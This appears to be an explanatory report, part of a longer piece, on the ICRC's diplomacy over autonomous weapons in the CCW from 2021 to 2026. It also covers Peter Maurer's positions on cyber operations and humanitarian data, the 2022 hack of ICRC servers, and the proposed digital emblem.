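The conference met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021. The GGE had failed to agree on a report for it, so delegates had only a summary by the group's chair, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. Maurer addressed them in a recorded statement, *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (2021). He warned of plans to use autonomous weapons against people, especially in towns and cities, with less human supervision. He said the ICRC did not have "a monopoly on solutions",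 but he asked for a clear commitment to its prohibitions and limits, and for a decision to start negotiating a new instrument.

The conference ended without an agreement to negotiate, as Reuters reported in Daily Sabah (2021). According to the United Nations (2022), states told the GGE to continue its work and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. Supporters of a treaty could use the mention of protocols to argue their case, since protocols are binding. The following March, the ICRC quoted that mention hopefully but complained that the mandate lacked a clear direction.

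Reaching Critical Will (2022) reported that the GGE's 2022 conclusions did little more than list the types of proposals that delegations had discussed. The group renewed its mandate for another year, although most delegations wanted to develop the proposals or negotiate a protocol. Delegations also disagreed about how long to meet in 2023, with Russia insisting on ten days and many others asking for twenty.

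### From Maurer to Spoljaric, 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, near the end of Maurer's term, the ICRC (2022) called for immediate, concrete steps towards a treaty. That October, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly. The ICRC's position did not change under Maurer's successor, Mirjana Spoljaric. In October 2023 she and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked world leaders to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026, as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

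The General Assembly took up the subject a few weeks later. The ICRC welcomed the support of 164 states for a resolution, proposed by Austria and 43 co-sponsors, that stressed the urgent need to address the concerns raised by autonomous weapons. Because the Assembly votes by majority, no single state can veto such a resolution, but the resolution does not oblige the CCW to act.

In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the GGE until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Supporters of a treaty could therefore treat the elements as a first draft, and opponents could take part without conceding that the result would be legally binding.

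The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned the elements into a "rolling text" that he revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70.

Spoljaric also told a UN meeting in May 2025 that the text was becoming a sound basis for negotiations. In that speech, *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), she encouraged states to look for a way to start negotiations "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings", without committing the ICRC to the CCW as the only forum.

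### The experts' text of September 2026

Because the GGE needed consensus, delegates could make progress by deleting any text that someone disliked. Belgium warned its colleagues against such a "consensus spree" before the last session, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will. The group adopted its report, including the elements, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's remarks to a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations.

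Much of what remained resembles the ICRC's restrictions. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements include a responsible chain of human command and appropriate limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale. Users should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and operators' excessive trust in the machine, and they cannot transfer responsibility to it. Russia and the United States did not block these elements, although they could have.

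But these measures are for complying with existing law, and the word "appropriate" lets each army decide how strict they are. The ICRC objected that the group had only confirmed general principles and failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report understated the progress in the talks, but judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

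### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric had renewed their appeal in August. They could no longer hope for a finished treaty by the end of the year, so they asked for negotiations to begin "now". They said the November conference offered "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

States came to the conference with different timetables. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed a first version of a non-binding document by the end of 2029 and a report in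 2031.

In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states voted on 29 October for a resolution calling on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. Almost the same number had voted in favour in 2023, but that resolution called for addressing concerns rather than for negotiations.

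Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, and states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority also backed Schialer's specific proposal, not just an instrument in principle.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how that majority gave way. Løvold openly supports a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of the wording. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed sure what that meant. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument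 with "binding and non-binding elements".

At around two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This was no longer a commitment to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included prohibitions and restrictions, the structure that Article 36 had praised in 2021 and the ICRC had recommended all along.

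The final document, numbered CCW/CONF.VII/11, gives the GGE ten days of meetings a year, according to 日本時事新聞. The group has to report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028 and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. It will also consider whether humanitarian law needs further development. This is a small advance on the previous mandate, under which the experts drew up only elements of an instrument. Whether the instrument will be legally binding is still undecided, and the GGE has to adopt its recommendation by consensus.

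The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. It called the outcome a missed opportunity, but saw the overwhelming majority's support for negotiations as a strong signal. Three days later Spoljaric (2026), in *No weapon, technology or method of war*, took the demand for human control to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States also each have a veto.

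### Staying in Geneva or leaving

Many campaigners now think the consensus rule makes a treaty impossible in the CCW. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said it raised doubts about whether the whole negotiating framework was viable. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere.

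The CCW's members have agreed by consensus to ban a weapon before, but no state wanted that weapon, blinding lasers, badly enough to block the ban. Russia and the United States have now opposed negotiations on autonomous weapons at two review conferences, five years apart, and the new mandate gives neither a reason to change its position by 2028.

A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include both of the ICRC's prohibitions, just as states were able to ban anti-personnel mines once they took the issue out of the CCW. It would bind only the states that joined, and those most likely to field these weapons would probably not join. States that want a treaty can prepare one outside the GGE while still taking part in the group, which next meets on 1 March 2027.

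## Maurer on cyber operations and humanitarian data, 2019 to 2022, and what followed

Two years before he called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, Maurer raised a similar worry about cyber operations, which are digital actions against a computer, network or data. On 13 March 2019 he gave a lecture in Geneva, the ICRC's *Changing world, unchanged protection?*, for the seventieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. He said that IHL clearly prohibits cyber attacks on civilian objects, as well as indiscriminate and disproportionate ones. But he asked what those rules mean in cyberspace, which he called "almost entirely dual-use". For example, the same data centre may hold both a hospital's records and an army's orders.

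He also asked how anyone can attribute a cyber attack, and what kind of operation triggers a conflict. He thought civilians might need "more tailor-made rules".

### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Suppose an army breaks into the control system of a regional power grid and switches the grid off for two days without physically damaging anything. The barracks it was targeting loses power, and so do the homes, shops and waterworks on the same lines.

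Many of IHL's most detailed rules apply only to "attacks". If the blackout is an attack, the army has to establish that the part of the grid it targets is a military objective, weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions to reduce it. Otherwise, the army can argue that it has to do none of this. Writing for the ICRC, Zhou (2026) explained in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that support is growing for treating a cyber operation as an attack if it can be expected to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects. How the law treats an operation that only disables a system is still unsettled.

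If the planners expect patients to die when the hospital's generators run out of fuel, the blackout arguably counts as an attack even on a narrow reading. An outage that deprives people of water, heating and wages but probably kills nobody is harder to classify. A bomb that disabled the same substation for two days would plainly be an attack, although people would be without power for just as long.

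Calling the operation an attack would oblige the army to count the civilians on the same lines before it acts, but would not forbid the operation in every case. That is a reply to any government that might argue that switching a grid off is gentler than bombing it, and that the law should not discourage armies from choosing the gentler method. Zhou wrote that an overly restrictive definition of attack may be difficult to reconcile with the purpose of IHL.

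Soldiers who burn down a land registry destroy a civilian object. If they delete its records from a server, the server still works, and no IHL treaty explicitly mentions data. According to Zhou, participants in discussions so far have recognised that where IHL specially protects an object or activity, it also protects the data that object or activity relies on. This would cover a hospital's patient files. Land titles and pension records have no such special rule, so their protection depends on how far the general rules on civilian objects extend to data.

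Some obligations apply even when an operation does not count as an "attack". Armies must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and they may not render useless the things a population needs to survive, such as drinking-water installations. A waterworks is therefore better protected against a purely digital shutdown than an office block or a bank.

### The address to Security Council members, August 2020

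Maurer raised the subject at an informal meeting of Security Council members in August 2020, at Indonesia's invitation. In the ICRC address *Cyber attacks are a known threat*, he listed what worried the organisation: electricity and water supplies cut off in countries at war, hospital services halted during a pandemic, an attempted attack on a petrochemical plant, and attacks on nuclear facilities. He said that several states had publicly acknowledged using cyber operations in military operations, and he expected more to do so.

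Maurer admitted that the ICRC could not confirm that any cyber operation had caused human casualties, and said that most operations had no apparent link to a conflict. IHL applies only in armed conflict, which limits what it can do about such operations, so Maurer also stressed the UN Charter's rules on the use of force. He called IHL the last layer of legal protection once a war has begun.

In May 2020, Maurer had joined an appeal that avoided this limit by calling on governments to declare cyber operations against health-care facilities unlawful and unacceptable "at all times", in peace as well as war. More than 40 international leaders signed it, according to the ICRC (2020). At a UN event that September, Maurer said that such operations had hampered hospitals or other health services in the Czech Republic, France, Spain, Thailand, the United States and South Africa. Robert Mardini, then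 the ICRC's director-general, later wrote that attacks like these had delayed the processing of COVID-19 tests and could force hospitals to postpone surgery. So there was evidence of harm to patients, although the ICRC could not confirm a death.

Maurer asked the Council's members to reaffirm and clarify the law that protects water, electricity and dangerous installations. He also wanted measures to build confidence between states, help for states with weaker defences, and cooperation with companies and universities, which develop most of the technology. He told them there should be no doubt that IHL prohibits attacks on civilian infrastructure, whether by bombs or by cyber means. Few governments would publicly disagree, but they differ on which operations count as attacks, which he did not address.

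### Civilian data as a "hostage", June 2022

In *The digitalisation of armed conflicts*, a June 2022 policy brief for the Brussels School of Governance, Maurer described cyber operations that had disabled electricity networks, disrupted digital government services and encrypted companies' data, without necessarily breaking anything or hurting anyone. He feared that states might use such operations to force concessions, holding each other's civilian infrastructure or data "hostage". A government could, for example, put pressure on a rival by stopping its pension payments, and a law that covered only physical damage would not apply.

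The brief also gave a full section to disinformation and hate speech, which the 2020 address had left out. Maurer had spoken about them elsewhere, including at the UN in September 2020, when he mentioned Myanmar, Ethiopia, Syria, Yemen and South Sudan. In the brief he acknowledged that the problem is old, citing the Rwandan radio station that incited massacres in 1994, but argued that digital systems had made harmful information spread faster and further. Online harassment can lead to violence or drive people from their homes. False stories about the ICRC can also make communities and armed groups refuse it access. He asked universities, technology companies, states and humanitarian organisations to study the harm together and find ways to address it.

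He was more specific about cyber operations. He wrote that military operators need clear procedures and that programmers can prevent malware from spreading indiscriminately. He suggested that states give medical and other essential services their own cloud storage and separate some military networks from civilian ones. For example, an enemy would have less reason to black out a town if the barracks there had its own power supply.

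Maurer wanted states to interpret and apply existing rules so that they adequately protect civilian systems and data. He did not ask for a cyber treaty. This was more cautious than his 2019 remark about tailor-made rules, and much more cautious than his position on autonomous weapons. He noted that states had made much progress towards affirming that existing law applies in cyberspace. One likely reason for his caution is that a demand for new law might have given some of them an excuse to doubt this again.

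He also expected cyber war to accompany conventional war rather than replace it. In *Interview with Peter Maurer*, from the end of his term, he predicted that physical, digital and space-based warfare would interact as "overlapping layers" of the same conflicts. If he is right, most military cyber operations will take place in wars that have already begun by other means, so his 2019 question about what triggers a conflict will matter less often, and the question of what counts as an attack will matter more.

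### Why humanitarian data can be dangerous

The ICRC itself holds a good deal of sensitive data. Through the Restoring Family Links programme, it works with the national Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies to search for missing people and reconnect families separated by war, disaster or migration. Staff need to know who a missing person is, where they were last seen and who is looking for them, details that would also help anyone who wanted to find that person for another reason.

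In his 2022 brief, Maurer described how a government or armed group could use stolen records to arrest or target its opponents, and how traffickers could use them to find children travelling alone. A detainee's file can also lead to the relatives named in it.

Data can also do harm without leaking. In the ICRC's June 2020 statement *Humanitarian effectiveness through new technology requires standards of control over data*, Balthasar Staehelin, its director for digital transformation and data, imagined hackers changing the parents' names in a database of unaccompanied children. Strangers then claim to be the parents, and the ICRC hands the children over to them because its own checks rely on the altered records. Staehelin also warned that governments might force an organisation to give up its data, especially biometric data such as fingerprints. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pose highest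 challenge to data controls in humanitarian efforts* identifies him as the speaker.

The ICRC and its partners called what is at stake "digital dignity". This was the theme of a conference that the ICRC organised with Norway and Switzerland at Wilton Park, a British centre for policy discussions. Wilton Park's *Digital Dignity in armed conflict* explained that misused or mishandled data could further damage the dignity and privacy of already vulnerable people, and that humanitarian agencies have a duty to "Do No Digital Harm". In practice, someone who gives a name and a thumbprint in return for food should not have to worry about where the thumbprint ends up.

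Maurer raised the same concern in December 2019, when he opened the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. In the ICRC's *International conference opening*, he told governments that his colleagues were worried about the "weaponization of humanitarian data" in combat, counter-terrorism and public-order policies. He said people in vulnerable situations had to be able to trust how others used their personal data. The conference adopted a resolution meant to keep family-tracing data for exclusively humanitarian purposes, but this moral commitment by governments could not bind hackers.

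### The cyberattack on the ICRC

On 19 January 2022 the ICRC announced that hackers had broken into servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families, and detainees. The data came from at least 60 national societies, according to the ICRC's release, *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). The release at first said that the attackers had targeted a Swiss company that stored data for the ICRC. The ICRC later corrected it to say that they had targeted the ICRC's own servers, which the company hosted.

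The ICRC (2022) published an unusually frank account of the breach. The intruders entered on 9 November 2021 through a known flaw in login software, for which the ICRC had not installed the available fix in time. They then posed as legitimate users, so encryption did not keep them from the data. They went unnoticed until the ICRC installed better detection tools as part of a planned upgrade. On 18 January, 70 days after the break-in, the ICRC confirmed that the intruders had had access to the data.

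The ICRC called the attack sophisticated and targeted, and gave good reasons. The hackers had written code to run only on these servers, and used tools that are not publicly available. But the missed update made the attack easier, and the ICRC acknowledged that its process for fixing such flaws had failed.

The ICRC took the servers offline at once, which shut down the systems behind Restoring Family Links, a programme that had been reuniting an average of 12 people a day with their families. Mardini reported in *Hacking the data of the world's most vulnerable is an outrage* that some 60 national societies lost access to their own case files just as relatives were searching for people after the volcanic eruption in Tonga. Staff kept a minimal service going with simple spreadsheets. They told people about the breach by telephone, letter and public announcement, and sometimes travelled to remote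 communities to tell them in person.

By June 2022 the systems were running again, though not yet at full capacity. The hackers had deleted nothing. The ICRC presumed that they had copied the data, but knew of no sign that anyone had published or traded it. Nobody had asked for a ransom.

The ICRC refused to guess who was responsible. Its head of data protection, Massimo Marelli, called the attack state-like, according to Devex's *ICRC says hack was state-like in nature*, but warned against jumping to conclusions. The refusal followed a position Maurer had set out in New York in September 2019, at an event with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Maurer argued in the ICRC's *Like in physical war, trust and truth will be the first victims* (2019) that attribution is intrinsically political and that the ICRC could not be the organisation responsible for it. An organisation that publicly accuses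 a government of hacking may lose access to that government's prisons. The ICRC instead offered to talk confidentially with whoever had carried out the attack.

### What the ICRC asked for afterwards

Mardini did most of the public speaking about the breach. He appealed to the hackers not to share, sell, leak or otherwise use the data. A month later, in an open letter, *ICRC cyber-attack*, he called for a firm consensus that humanitarian data must never be attacked.

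The law was of limited help. The intruders neither disabled the servers nor deleted anything, so even a broad definition of "attack" would probably not cover what they did. And since the ICRC did not know who they were, it could not show that the operation was connected to an armed conflict. In *Humanitarian data and digital infrastructures must be protected against digital threats* (2022), its statement to a UN working group on information security, the ICRC relied on the duties of warring parties to allow and facilitate humanitarian work and to protect relief staff and supplies. It added that humanitarian organisations also need protection in natural disasters and other emergencies, and asked states to reaffirm that no one may target these organisations, their staff or their data, online or offline.

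Maurer made much the same request in his June brief. He wanted states to say unequivocally that cyber operations against humanitarian organisations and their data are unacceptable, and to make sure that the law and their policies protect both. In February, Daniel Stauffacher of the Swiss think tank ICT4Peace had suggested a quicker option, in which 50 or 70 states would simply declare that they would not attack humanitarian organisations or hospitals (ICT4Peace, 2022). Those states could act without the agreement of the states most likely to carry out such operations, but their declaration would not restrain those states.

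The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's Council of Delegates adopted a resolution in June 2022. Rodenhäuser, Pelucchi and De France summarised it as covering the movement's own responsibility for cyber security and data protection as well as what states should do. Mardini later recommended "an attitude of frugality" in collecting data, according to CDAC Network's *The digital frontier*. Collecting less data leaves less for hackers to steal, but family tracing still requires some personal details, such as a missing child's name.

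### A red cross for computers

Maurer's most concrete proposal was a digital emblem, which would mark servers and data as belonging to a protected medical or humanitarian organisation. A red cross on a hospital roof shows pilots that the law protects the building, but someone breaking into the hospital's network sees no such sign. The ICRC published a report on the idea with the Australian Red Cross in November 2022, shortly after Maurer left.

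The emblem would help a military operator who wants to obey the law avoid hitting a hospital's server by mistake, which is a real danger on shared networks. It would not block anyone, so it would not have stopped the people who broke into the ICRC, who had written code for its servers and evidently knew which machines they wanted. It might also show less scrupulous hackers where to look. A painted red cross carries the same risk, but armies have found it useful for more than 160 years.

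States have been cautious about committing to the emblem. The ICRC's *Preventing and minimizing digital threats to people affected by armed conflict*, circulated in November 2023, set out ideas for a resolution that would have encouraged the ICRC to propose a technical solution and give states options for writing the emblem into IHL. The resolution that the International Conference adopted in 2024 encouraged the ICRC only to keep consulting and to "further assess and clarify the specific purpose and technical feasibility" of an emblem. Technology companies were keener, and the nearly 160 members of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord pledged to champion the emblem, according to Rodenhäuser's *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*.

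### The advisory board and the 2024 resolution

Maurer also chaired a Global Advisory Board on digital threats, which the ICRC convened in 2021 and which continued under Spoljaric until 2023. He credited the idea to the ICRC's legal division, and valued it because lawyers alone could not settle how law should apply to such mixed forms of warfare. The board had 18 members, who were leaders and experts from law, the military, policy, technology and security. Its final report, *Protecting Civilians Against Digital Threats During Armed Conflict*, made 25 recommendations to warring parties, states, technology companies and humanitarian organisations. The report's first principle was that everyone who conducts digital operations connected to an armed conflict must respect IHL, including civilians who take part from home.

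The 2024 resolution gave Maurer part of what he had asked for after the breach. States agreed that IHL protects civilians against the risks of digital activities in armed conflict. They called on each other and on warring parties to respect and protect humanitarian personnel and objects, including with regard to such activities. They also called on warring parties to protect infrastructure that serves several countries, such as undersea cables. Rodenhäuser, an ICRC legal adviser, called the resolution a landmark but only a first step. It is not a treaty, and it did not settle when disabling a system amounts to an attack or how far the general rules protect civilian data.

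### The talks of 2026

States are now discussing both questions in two places. One is an initiative on respect for IHL that Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched with the ICRC in September 2024. Its group on digital technology published a draft outcome document on 1 April 2026 and aimed to finish it by the end of the year. The document is meant to give states a shared understanding of existing law, which is what Maurer asked for in 2022. Such an understanding is easier to reach than a treaty because it creates no new obligations, but that also means a government can ignore it if it rejects the document's interpretation of the word "attack".

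The UN's new permanent forum on the subject, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in July 2026. Noa Schreuer, an ICRC legal adviser, asked states to work on operations that cause non-physical damage and on the protection of civilian data, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026). She also asked them to discuss civilian hackers, the safety of data centres, and ways to stop warring parties from recruiting and using children through digital activities.

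The ICRC went further on AI than Maurer had in 2022. Schreuer said existing IHL applies to cyber operations that use AI, but that states should assess whether it offers enough protection as these operations become more autonomous, or whether they need additional legal limits.
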